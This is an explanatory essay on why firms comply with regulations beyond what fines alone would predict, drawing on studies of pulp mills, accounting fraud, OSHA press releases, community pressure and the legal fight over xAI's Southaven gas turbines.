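Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, found that mills already discharging less than half of what their permits allow cut their discharges further after a fine elsewhere, even though that fine should not matter to them. The 251 mills they studied over 14 years discharged, on average, 38% of the permitted amount of oxygen-depleting waste and 31% of the permitted suspended solids. In the year after a fine, total discharges of both in the state fell by about 7%, and most of the reduction came from mills already within their limits.

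One reason is that a mill cannot fully control what it discharges. Microorganisms break down much of the waste, and their performance varies with temperature, acidity and other conditions. About half of the violations for oxygen-depleting waste came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit. A manager therefore chooses a target, z, knowing that the actual discharge will sometimes be much higher. Let F(z) be the expected penalty if the regulator fined every violation, and P the manager's estimate of the chance that it will fine any particular one. As the target rises, the expected penalty rises at the rate P × F′(z), where F′(z) is the rate at which F rises with z. When the regulator fines a neighbouring mill, P increases and a lower target becomes worthwhile. The change should be greatest at mills with erratic discharges, as it was for oxygen-depleting waste.

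Mills with more erratic discharges did not clearly differ from others in how much they cut suspended solids. But the same treatment removes both solids and the other waste, and solids fell most at mills at high risk of violating the limit on the other waste. The reduction in solids therefore seems to have been partly a side effect of reducing that waste.

Firms can over-comply in this way without any sense of duty. Shimshack and Ward explain why discharges fall after a fine, but don't try to explain why average discharges are so low to begin with. A mill might keep them low because it fears accidental violations, expects stricter limits later, or has customers who care about pollution.

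### Misjudged risks

Even weak enforcement could produce a lot of compliance if managers overestimate the chance of punishment. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Marcelo Bérgolo and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to test how firms respond to information about that risk. They sent letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, and some of the letters included figures on the probability of an audit and the size of penalties.

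Firms that received information about audits paid more tax. The Allingham–Sandmo model predicts that firms told of a higher audit risk will comply more, but they did not. The researchers suggest that mentioning audits frightened people, who then largely disregarded the probability. If so, the firms were still responding to enforcement, but multiplying the probability of an audit by the penalty would not predict their response.

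American managers also have only a vague idea of the penalties they face. In a study published in 2005, Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed the people responsible for environmental compliance at 233 firms in eight industries. For each industry they picked a serious case from the firms' state or region, such as an aluminium fabricator in Louisiana that paid $1.1 million for discharging contaminated wastewater. They described the violation and asked what would happen to a firm that committed it.

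The median respondent thought the authorities had a 70% chance of detecting a violation, and nearly all expected a fine to follow. But of those who guessed the size of the fine, 68% guessed about a tenth of the actual amount, and only 4% guessed about ten times the actual amount. Overestimating the chance of detection could therefore explain some excess compliance, but underestimating the fine would offset part of that effect.

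### Reminders and reassurance

Thornton and colleagues also asked whether news of penalties had changed what firms did. Only 42% of respondents remembered the case from their own industry, although 89% recalled that some company had recently paid a fine. Almost two-thirds said their firm had at some point taken action after hearing about a penalty elsewhere. The usual response was to review the firm's existing environmental programme, but 32% had changed equipment and 23% employee training.

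The firms that thought detection likely or fines large were no more likely than the others to have acted, though they should have been if firms were recalculating their risks. The comparison is imperfect because the survey asked about current beliefs but about action at any time in the past. Respondents were also reporting their own firms' good behaviour, and nobody checked their answers.

Thornton and colleagues propose that when a firm already intends to comply, news of a penalty also reminds its managers to check that their procedures are working and reassures them that competitors who cheat are punished. They trace the idea of reassurance to Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along as long as the government caught the 5%.

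Reassurance that violators are punished can work through a firm's profits. If every electroplater has to treat its wastewater, all of them can charge enough to cover the cost. If one stops and goes unpunished, it can undercut the rest, and the gain from violating, g, rises for everyone. Fairness also matters, because a manager who feels obliged to obey may stop feeling that way when others profit from cheating. Either way, one fine can sustain compliance at many firms that never expected to be fined. Such firms would need more reassurance where competition is intense, as it is among AI developers.

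Longer interviews at 34 electroplating and chemical firms support this account. Many managers said that standards across the industry would decline without effective enforcement, and their usual complaint was that others escaped punishment or received light penalties. Only two of the 17 electroplating firms said that a penalty at another company had led them to take a specific environmental measure. Most treated compliance as unavoidable and had stopped asking whether a violation would be profitable. Thornton and colleagues call this "implicit general deterrence" and attribute it to decades of enforcement, so it may not exist where a regulator is new.

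### How much of the excess this explains

Gray and Shimshack's 2011 review, *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*, concluded that inspections and penalties substantially reduce later violations, both at the firms that receive them and at others, and that they lower emissions. The rise in pollution around coal plants during the 2018–19 government shutdown also suggests that enforcement reduces pollution. But this research mostly measures what happens when enforcement becomes somewhat stronger or weaker, so it cannot show how many firms would comply if enforcement had never existed.

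Which explanations could work depends partly on how far the cost of complying exceeds the expected fine. In the example above, repeated enforcement makes firms comply even when complying costs a little over twice the expected fine. That might be enough to explain compliance by a large paper mill that sees an inspector every year, but it is far too little to explain why an employer spends $10,000 a year on guarding machines to avoid an expected penalty of $375. Misjudged risk could explain the employer's spending. If the employer thought the yearly chance of a $40,000 penalty was 25% instead of 0.94%, the guards would be worth the money. The survey answers make such a large error plausible, but the same survey found no link between the risk that managers perceived and what their firms did.

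Enforcement therefore probably accounts for a good part of the extra compliance, but only some of this effect comes from calculation. Much of it seems to come from habit and reassurance, which past enforcement created and a few visible penalties sustain. Almost half of the managers in the longer interviews also said they complied because it was right, though they found it hard to separate this from self-interest and were tempted to backslide when improvements were expensive.

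The large chemical companies, by contrast, described the law as a baseline that they usually exceeded by a wide margin, and said fines played little part in their decisions. They were more worried about what investors, customers and neighbours would do if they learned of a violation.

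## Losses of reputation with investors, customers and workers

A firm suffers a reputational penalty when people who deal with it learn of a violation, infer that it may treat them badly too, and then buy less from it, charge it more for loans or ask for higher pay. Starbucks, for example, ended its relationship with a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised widespread safety violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

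Many people who learn of a violation have no way to hurt the firm. In *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999) explain why polluters may lose little reputation, using the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The fishermen downstream lose their catch, but they are not the company's customers. The customers could go elsewhere, but they have little reason to, because their parts are plated as well as before. The researchers contrast this with Beech-Nut, whose apple juice for infants turned out to be coloured sugar water. Parents could punish Beech-Nut by buying another brand.

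### Reading the loss from share prices

Economists usually estimate R, the reputational penalty, with an event study. A company's share price reflects its expected profits, so a sudden fall when news of a violation breaks shows how much investors think the violation will cost. The researcher works out how the shares normally move with the market and uses this to predict how much they would have changed without the news. The actual change minus the predicted change is called the abnormal return.

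Suppose a company worth $1 billion has shares that normally move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day the news breaks, the market rises 0.5% and the shares fall 3.4%. They should have risen 0.6%, so the abnormal return is −4%, or a loss of $40 million. If the company later pays a $6 million fine, $9 million in damages and $10 million for clean-up, then

R = 40 − 6 − 9 − 10 = $15 million.

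The subtraction assumes that investors predict the later payments correctly on average. R also includes anything the researcher did not subtract, such as lawyers' fees and the time managers spend on the investigation. If the firm has to stop a profitable violation, the lost profit is counted in R too, although it belongs in g, the gain from breaking the rule.

### Accounting fraud

The largest estimates of reputational loss come from studies of firms that deceived their investors. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 American firms that faced federal enforcement actions between 1978 and 2002 for misrepresenting their finances. Regulators fined only 47 of them, and the median fine was $890,000.

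Fraud needs one more subtraction. If a company has exaggerated its assets, its shares were overpriced, and they would fall on the truth coming out even if nobody thought worse of the managers. Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction from the assets that each firm later wrote off, multiplied by the usual ratio of market value to book value in its industry. For the 384 firms with enough data, the sums were:

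| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fall in market value | 152.5 |
| Less fines | 5.0 |
| Less class-action settlements | 8.6 |
| Less correction of inflated value | 37.4 |
| Reputational penalty | 101.5 |

The loss from damaged reputation was about 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties together. For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

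The correction is the weakest part of the calculation. Investors who discover that a company invented its profits may also decide that its business was never going to grow, and the shares would then fall by more than the write-off implies. Part of the loss that the table attributes to reputation would actually reflect a worse business. But the correction would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. When the economists raised the ratio of market to book value by half, R was still more than five times the legal penalties. The result also doesn't depend on firms that were already failing, since R made up an even larger share of the loss among those that survived.

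These losses occur only if the firm is caught, so we still have to multiply them by p, the probability of being caught. The authorities brought roughly 40 enforcement actions for every 100 firms that restated their accounts. If p is 40%, a firm that inflates its value by a dollar faces an expected legal penalty of 14 cents and an expected reputational penalty of $1.08. The true probability could be much lower, because some frauds never lead to a restatement. Karpoff and colleagues also call their figures very rough.

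Even so, 585 firms were willing to risk a loss of reputation. A large loss falls mainly on shareholders, and may not deter managers whose bonuses depend on this year's share price.

### Pollution

By contrast, the same method shows little reputational loss from environmental violations. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that violators lost a significant amount of market value, but only about as much as they paid in legal penalties. Firms that faced larger legal penalties also lost more market value.

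*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. Firms' share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation and 1.58% when it reported formal charges. Excluding cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss appeared to come from damage to reputation, but this share was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

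In the earlier study, from 1999, shares fell by an average of 1.55% in 35 cases where the first news was an allegation or a charge and the eventual legal cost was known. The fines, damages and clean-up costs came to 1.70% of the firms' value, so subtracting them from the fall in share value leaves no loss to attribute to reputation. Investors apparently expected the firms to pay for the damage and then carry on much as before.

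Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the 2005 calculation and confirmed its result. They again found no significant reputational penalty on average when they applied the method to more recent cases, though they may have expected greater public concern about the environment to change the result.

Although the average is roughly zero, customers do sometimes punish a firm for harming other people. Johnson cites evidence that BP's sales and margins fell significantly in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers. Firms that have built a good reputation may have more to lose. *Rhetoric, Reality, and Reputation* (2019) found that companies with better reputations for social responsibility lost more share value when they faced environmental lawsuits.

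Event studies of violators may miss the firms that would suffer the largest reputational losses. A company that would lose most of its customers over a pollution scandal has a strong reason not to pollute, so it may never appear in the sample. The losses these studies measure could therefore be smaller than what compliant firms would have lost.

### Harm to customers and harm to outsiders

Fraud and pollution differ in more than who gets hurt, so comparing studies of the two can't prove that the victim's identity matters. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, compared different kinds of victim using only breaches of financial rules, in one country and mostly under one regulator.

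The study used British cases from 2001 to 2011, when the authorities normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over. Investors then learned from a single announcement what the firm had done and what it had to pay, and private lawsuits rarely followed. This removed most of the guesswork about what investors expected, which is harder to avoid in the American studies because the news may come out over several years. From 341 enforcement cases, the study kept 40 that involved listed companies and had no leaks or other confounding news.

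In 26 of these cases, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable mortgage products or announcing bad news late. In the other 14, it had harmed people who did not trade with it, for example by breaking rules against money laundering or manipulating the price of another company's shares.

| Average, as % of the firm's market value | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
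|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62 | +0.24 |
| Fine | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Compensation | 0.18 | 0 |
| Change attributed to reputation | −2.31 | +0.43 |

The gains in the right-hand column are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Firms that harmed outsiders paid larger fines relative to their size, yet investors hardly reacted. Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss (R) was about nine times the fine, or about five times the fine and compensation combined. All of that loss came from cases in which firms wronged customers or investors.

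Armour and colleagues also checked whether the losses were profits that firms would no longer make from the misconduct. They found that shares fell no further when the misconduct had clearly been making money, as with mis-selling, than when it had not, as with poor protection of customers' data. If forgone profits explained the losses, shares should have fallen further for the profitable misconduct.

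With only fourteen cases, the estimate for harm to outsiders is imprecise and would be compatible with a true fall of about 2%, although the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The fines were also very small relative to the banks that paid them. In 2002, for example, the Royal Bank of Scotland paid £750,000 over money-laundering controls, which investors may have considered too small to matter.

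Still, the result agrees with the American work on pollution, and it suggests that reputational losses often explain little of firms' excess compliance with rules that protect outsiders. For these rules, R is often close to zero, so a firm's condition for complying reduces to g ≤ p × F + m. The state then has to rely on fines and inspections, or on managers' reluctance to break the law. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues argued that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders. They noted that later sanctions on banks for rigging interest-rate benchmarks and currency markets were far larger than those in their sample.

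Outsiders can sometimes put pressure on a firm in other ways, for example when neighbours oppose its next permit. Share prices should reflect the resulting losses if investors foresee them, but averaging across hundreds of firms may hide a threat that matters to only a few plants.

### OSHA's press releases

Unlike the fishermen downstream, workers supply labour that the firm endangering them needs. Matthew Johnson's study of OSHA's press releases tests whether employers respond to this. It measures compliance directly, by looking at what other firms did after the bad publicity rather than what investors thought.

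In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. Only about 1% of inspections led to penalties that large. The offices sent the releases, which described what inspectors had found, to local newspapers and trade publications. The head of OSHA called this "regulation by shaming". According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, he also said company lawyers had told him that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

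Johnson compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for press releases. A factory fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger fine. Comparing all areas with and without press releases would be misleading, because the releases were about the worst offenders and dangerous workplaces may cluster together. OSHA had not made the cutoff public, so employers could not easily negotiate their penalties below it, and the number of penalties did not jump suspiciously at that point.

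The offices followed the rule loosely. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points, as Johnson reports in the *Online Appendix* to the published article. Over the next three years, inspectors who visited other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection if the original penalty had been just above the cutoff. Since only about a quarter of those penalties led to an extra press release, the effect of a release itself must be about four times as large:

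0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations.

Inspectors near workplaces just below the cutoff found an average of 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of 73%. By comparison, Johnson cites an estimate that an OSHA inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28–48%. Serious accidents also became less common nearby, which suggests that employers did more than correct their paperwork. The effect was smaller further away, but inspectors still found 0.66 fewer violations per inspection when the circle was widened to 50 kilometres.

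The 73% estimate has a wide margin of error, and a true effect of around 20% would also fit the data. The comparison with inspections is less certain still. In the 2020 published version, Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. A December 2017 draft gave a figure of 40 or more, despite reporting the same 73%. The conversion evidently depends a lot on its assumptions, but with either figure, a press release would be a very cheap way to enforce the rules.

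### Why unions mattered

The improvement varied with union strength. Johnson divided the workplaces by how many of the inspected firms in the county had been unionised before the policy began. A press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection within ten kilometres where unions were relatively strong, but the estimate was almost exactly zero where they were weak. The pattern was the same when he compared states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which stop unions from requiring all the workers they represent to pay fees. A press release had no detectable effect in states with these laws.

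Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid trouble with their workers. If the news had worked mainly by making employers more afraid of an OSHA fine, compliance should have improved in areas with weak unions too, because OSHA can fine firms there just as easily. Workers who read about an unguarded machine at a nearby factory may ask about the one at their own, but this puts pressure on the employer only if they can back up the question by bargaining, striking or leaving. Strong unions can also improve the bargaining position of non-union workers nearby, and compliance improved in strongly unionised areas whether or not the particular workplace had a union.

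This fits the account of R at the start of the section. Publicity alone was not enough, because people in weakly unionised counties could read the same kind of news and draw the same conclusions about their employers but had less power to punish them.

Unions also help workers complain to OSHA, so a press release might raise p more where unions are strong, and employers there would then be responding to enforcement after all. Johnson's evidence on what employers learned from the releases doesn't settle this. Violations of the standards named in a release and violations of other standards each fell by 0.22 per inspection. That suggests a general effort to improve safety, though the drop was proportionally larger for the named standards, which had accounted for fewer violations to begin with. States with strong unions also differ from other states in their industries and politics. For serious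 accidents, the difference between areas with strong unions and other areas points the same way but is too imprecise to rely on.

The local press seems to have mattered as well. The effect on workplaces five to 50 kilometres away was about three times as large where the main newspaper served a small area, and small newspapers were more likely to print the story.

### Tax

Concern for reputation less obviously deters firms from avoiding tax, because the immediate victim is the state and shareholders gain if the firm gets away with paying less. Yet when John Graham and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 corporate tax executives for *Incentives for Tax Planning and Avoidance* (2014), 69% rated possible harm to their firm's reputation as an important reason for turning down a tax-planning strategy.

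In *The Reputational Costs of Tax Avoidance* (2014), John Gallemore, Edward Maydew and Jacob Thornock looked for reputational harm to 118 firms that had been publicly accused of using tax shelters, which are arrangements that exist mainly to reduce tax. The firms did not lose significant sales, and their top executives were no more likely to lose their jobs.

Both findings could be true. Executives may overestimate how much customers care about tax, and a mistaken fear can deter a firm from using shelters as well as an accurate one. Or the firms with the most to lose may have avoided shelters, leaving only firms with less to lose among the 118. Executives may also simply prefer to tell researchers that they care about their reputation.

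If firms strongly fear bad publicity, disclosure laws should lead them to pay more tax. In *Corporate Tax Disclosure*, Hoopes, Robinson and Slemrod (2023) reviewed the evidence and found little sign of this. Australia and Japan published information from companies' tax returns, but companies do not seem to have reported more taxable income as a result. Media campaigns to shame particular companies do not appear to have raised extra revenue either.

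Yet some firms took steps to avoid disclosing their tax affairs. Hoopes and colleagues suggest that these firms may have feared for their reputations, wanted to keep information from competitors, or found it cheap to escape the rules. If they did fear for their reputations, they responded by hiding their tax affairs instead of paying more tax. Much of the tax planning in these studies is also legal, so the public may struggle to tell which companies broke the law, whereas a safety violation at a named factory is much easier to understand.

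### When rivals share the blame

All the estimates so far treat reputation as belonging to a single firm, but customers often judge a group of firms together. Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues studied this in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, using the scandal that began in 2015 when it emerged that Volkswagen had cheated on American emissions tests. The scandal reduced American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, costing them billions of dollars in revenue. Opinions about these companies on social media also worsened. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that Volkswagen had damaged the shared reputation of German car engineering, and that this damage outweighed any gain German rivals made from winning its customers.

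The extra pollution from Volkswagen's diesel cars harmed outsiders, but the company had also deceived customers who bought the cars believing they were clean. That gave other buyers a selfish reason to wonder whether they could trust similar companies.

When firms share a reputation, part of the damage from one firm's violation can fall on its rivals. The violator's own R is then smaller than the total loss, so it has less reason to be careful than would be best for the industry as a whole. A careful firm also gains less from its care if customers cannot tell it apart from the others. But because its rivals' conduct affects its sales, it has a reason to support stricter enforcement, or to press for common standards and outside checks. Public rankings, such as those that compare AI developers on safety, could make it easier to tell firms apart, provided that their readers have something the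 firms want.

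## Pressure from local communities and the social licence to operate

People living near a polluting plant can complain to the regulator, sue, oppose the firm's next permit or ask politicians for stricter rules, though they can rarely punish the firm as customers. Managers use the term "social licence" for the acceptance a firm needs from the community and other groups able to obstruct its activity. Most accounts credit the term to Jim Cooney, an executive at the Canadian mining company Placer Dome, who used it in 1997. A firm's "licence to operate" had traditionally meant only its legal permits.

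Complaints raise the probability of detection, p, because they alert the regulator to violations its inspectors would have missed, and lawsuits can raise the penalty, F. Neighbours can also impose costs on a firm that has broken no rule. Suppose a mill wants to build a new production line, and each month of delay would cost it $1 million. If angry residents have a 50% chance of holding up the permit for a year, the expected cost is $6 million, and it would be worth spending up to that much to win them over, even if the mill faced no fines.

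### Fourteen pulp mills

The main evidence comes from pulp mills, which smell bad and can poison rivers. In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, who also surveyed American managers about fines, studied 14 mills in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia, Washington and Georgia. They chose mills with the same production technology, conducted about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, activists and others, and collected water pollution figures for 1998 and 1999.

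All the mills generally complied with their permits. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton 2002), an earlier paper from the project, reported that the nine American and Canadian mills with comparable figures discharged on average 37% of what their permits allowed. This over-compliance is close to what Shimshack and Ward found at other American mills.

Regulation explained much of the fall in pulp mills' pollution over time. British Columbia's 22 mills cut their oxygen-depleting waste per ton of pulp by 91% between 1990 and 1999. Across the industry, the largest reductions came from expensive equipment, which firms often installed because they expected new rules to require it.

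But regulation did not explain why some mills still polluted much more than others. The three mills with the lowest discharges of oxygen-depleting waste averaged 1,088 kg a day, and the three with the highest averaged 4,769 kg. American regulators have a reputation for punishing more readily than those in the other countries, yet American mills did no better. Mills in the same state differed from each other as much as mills in different jurisdictions did.

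Community pressure seemed to explain some of the difference in pollution between two mills in the same American state, referred to as TS and JF. TS stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices, and several environmental groups watched it closely. JF was the main employer in a small town miles from the nearest city. TS discharged far less oxygen-depleting waste, even though JF belonged to a larger company with more money. When a pipe burst at TS and foam spread across the bay, managers shut the mill, put a barrier around the foam, and phoned both the regulators and the community. JF's managers felt much less vulnerable to local opinion.

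This evidence comes from only one pair of mills, and the researchers could not quantify community pressure. Pressure was also not enough by itself, since TS became open to activists only after its management changed.

The researchers therefore also looked at managers' attitudes and habits, and sorted the mills into five types: Environmental Laggards, Reluctant Compliers, Committed Compliers, Environmental Strategists and True Believers. No mill was a true laggard. Mills with more committed management tended to pollute less, with a correlation (1 being perfect) of 0.76 for oxygen-depleting waste, 0.66 for suspended solids and 0.57 for chlorinated compounds. Among the seven American mills with data on chemical spills, the True Believers had none.

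These correlations may overstate the effect of attitudes. The researchers judged management style partly by what managers had done, such as training staff and auditing their own mills, so some of the correlation with performance comes from how they measured style. Money may also have influenced both style and performance. Companies with higher profit margins in the early 1990s tended to have more committed management and cleaner mills at the end of the decade. However, two mills that struggled financially throughout the 1990s were True Believers with good records.

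### How the three licences affect each other

Gunningham and colleagues describe a mill as holding three licences. The regulatory licence is its permits and legal duties, the economic licence is the return its investors demand, and the social licence is the tolerance of neighbours and activists.

The law can strengthen the social licence by giving neighbours a formal say. New Zealand's Resource Management Act let individuals challenge changes to a mill's permit. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994–95, and 32 people spoke at its hearings. Because objections could delay a project for years, managers had good reason to take them seriously.

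Neighbours and activists can also change the law. In November 1988, scientists found dioxins, a family of toxic chlorine compounds, in shellfish near a mill in British Columbia. After campaigns by Greenpeace and others, the province tightened its pollution limits in 1989, and in 1991 it ordered mills to stop discharging chlorinated compounds by the end of 2002. The highest discharge from any mill in the province fell from 6 kg per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 kg in 1998. Greenpeace also organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, which threatened the mills' sales and so their economic licence.

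Good relations with neighbours can make regulators more flexible too. The mill TS wanted to start cleaning up a contaminated site, but the authorities were reluctant to approve its plan. Local environmental groups supported the mill, and its manager said the resulting settlement saved millions of dollars.

The economic licence limits what the other two can achieve. One mill tried bleaching without any chlorine compounds, lost too much money and gave up. A law can push mills further than neighbours can, because it makes competitors pay for the same equipment.

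### Trucking firms and the conditions for pressure

The same three researchers found a very different situation among small trucking firms in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009). These firms were numerous, attracted little notice and had little money to spare. People near a pulp mill know where the smell comes from, but people beside a busy road breathe exhaust from thousands of trucks and cannot tell which owners neglected their engines. Even if they could identify an owner, one in a crowded market may be unable to afford a cleaner truck.

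The contrast suggests that community pressure works only if people notice the harm and can trace it to a firm. It also seems to require that the firm cannot easily move its site, and so will continue to depend on the same neighbours, that those neighbours are organised enough to press a demand, and that the firm has enough profit to meet it.

For community pressure to work, officials also have to respond to complaints. Gunningham and colleagues describe an asbestos mine where dust far exceeded the legal limit. The regulators were so close to the company that they ignored complaints and warned it before inspections.

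### Objections to the idea

One objection is that the social licence is too vague to explain anything. Nobody issues it, its terms vary from town to town, and a researcher can always say afterwards that a firm cleaned up for fear of losing it. Gunningham and colleagues accept that the terms are ambiguous, but argue that firms and communities settle them by negotiation. Researchers could still test the idea by specifying in advance what threat a firm faces, such as by checking whether mills spend more on odour control when they need a new permit.

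Firms can also use the idea of a social licence to manage opposition without polluting less. Some mills tried to quiet complaints by providing better drinking water, or ran publicity campaigns in schools. A mill in New Zealand fought Greenpeace with court injunctions and its own media campaign, and it had the worst record in the sample for oxygen-depleting waste and suspended solids.

Elsewhere, pressure from activists preceded real reductions in pollution. Greenpeace activists climbed one company's office tower and hung a banner, which managers described as a wake-up call. Its mill's discharge of oxygen-depleting waste later fell from about 15,000 pounds a day in 1990 to about 5,000 in the mid-1990s. The company also expected a stricter permit, so the protest probably explains only part of the reduction.

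A more serious problem with community pressure is that it protects organised communities more than others. Poor or divided communities may struggle to agree on demands or make officials listen, and a town that badly needs jobs may put up with a mill's smell. Neighbours may also focus on less serious harms. One mill spent $13 million on odour control that the law did not require, although regulators generally consider odour a minor environmental problem.

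Laws that make emissions data public and give residents the right to sue can reduce this inequality. National organisations can lend their lawyers to weaker communities, and a campaign in one town can produce a rule that protects others, as it did in British Columbia.

### xAI's gas turbines

AI data centres resemble pulp mills more than trucks because they are large, fixed and often noisy. xAI, now part of SpaceX, trains its Grok chatbot at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not supply enough electricity in time, so the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that by July 2026 state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines there, more than twice as many as the company had acknowledged.

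Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no air permits because the turbines sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. Outsiders could still see what was happening because Simon (2026) published aerial images of the plant in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*.

In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups enforce its rules in court. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the complaint covers at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release roughly 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides each year. It wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

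Even the maximum penalty might be less than the company gains by not waiting for the grid. If each of the 27 turbines counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt, so 495 megawatts could bring in about $14–16 million a day. Profit would be lower, and a court could count the violations differently, but the comparison suggests why a company might accept the legal risk.

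The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused the department's request to end the case. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department can end the lawsuit. On 30 October, Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the Mississippi regulator's view does not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

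Residents have won little so far. The company agreed in July to remove all the temporary turbines (Nguyen, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, 2026), but the exemption had already assumed that no turbine would stay for a full year. In November the state permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*, 2026). A $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the noise, and CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights* quotes the mayor advising residents to "consider selling."

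Southaven seems to meet most of the conditions for effective pressure. People can hear the turbines and know who owns them, the plant would be expensive to move, national organisations are helping residents, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June. But the company values speed highly, and many of the officials who could slow the company down have supported it.

State regulators say the company could face $6.1 million in fines over alleged water permit violations, according to *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026). But by the revenue estimate above, 495 megawatts of computing would earn that much in less than half a day.

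### Opposition to other data centres

Opponents have had more success elsewhere. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns in the United States, estimated in 2025 that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion over about two years. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that American voters overwhelmingly rejected data centre projects and initiatives on 3 November 2026. Neither source gives the share of proposed projects that opponents stop, and some delayed projects may still go ahead.

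Opponents probably have the most power before construction, while the developer still needs permits. But the developer can also still go elsewhere then, so if a well-organised town refuses, the project may move to one less able to resist. Data centres offer a town fewer jobs than pulp mills did. Harress reports that the six planned around Southaven should create only 100 jobs. Residents who object therefore have fewer local jobs to lose than people in JF's company town, although the tax revenue may still matter to local officials.

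### What neighbours cannot see

Residents can press a developer about turbine noise, air and water quality, and electricity bills because they can check these themselves. They have little information about the risks from its models because they cannot see how it trains them or whether it tests them for dangerous abilities. They also have no special reason to make safety testing a condition of their support, since the harm from a dangerous model might fall anywhere. They can slow training by holding up the power supply, but that delays both careful and careless developers.

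## Felt duty and the legitimacy of the rules

Neighbours, customers and regulators can react only to what they learn about. Felt duty, which is part of m, could lead a firm to comply even when nobody would find out about a violation. Researchers have mostly studied it by asking managers why they comply and comparing their answers with what their firms do.

These surveys usually sort motives into three kinds. Economic motives concern money, such as the fear of fines, lost sales or delays. Social motives concern the approval of people who matter to the manager, such as inspectors, other firms in the trade, or friends and family. Normative motives are forms of felt duty, where the manager thinks the firm ought to obey. Vibeke Nielsen and Christine Parker's model of business compliance, reproduced in *Regulatory Theory*, assumes that firms act on a mixture of all three. In the model, conduct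 also depends on the firm's characteristics, its capacities, how it carries out decisions, and outside events.

### Tyler's theory of legitimacy

The best-known account of where felt duty comes from is *Why People Obey the Law*, by the American psychologist Tom Tyler. As Rorie, Simpson and colleagues explain in *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018), Tyler thinks people obey partly because a law matches their own morality and partly because they see the authorities behind it as legitimate. Someone who considers a rule pointless would not follow it on moral grounds alone, but she may still follow it if she accepts that the authorities are entitled to decide.

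Tyler argued that legitimacy depends mainly on how authorities treat people, and less on whether the outcome favours them. People want to tell their side of the story and be treated like anyone else in the same position. They also look for signs that officials are unbiased, use accurate information, respect them, and would let them appeal against a mistake. People treated this way come to feel obliged to obey, and keep obeying when punishment is unlikely. Several studies of individuals support the theory, including a randomised trial of police traffic stops in Queensland.

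The idea that people comply when they feel respected is harder to apply to firms, because only individuals, such as managers, can feel respected. Fair treatment by an inspector will change what the firm does only if the person who met the inspector stays in the job and either makes the relevant decisions or can persuade those who do.

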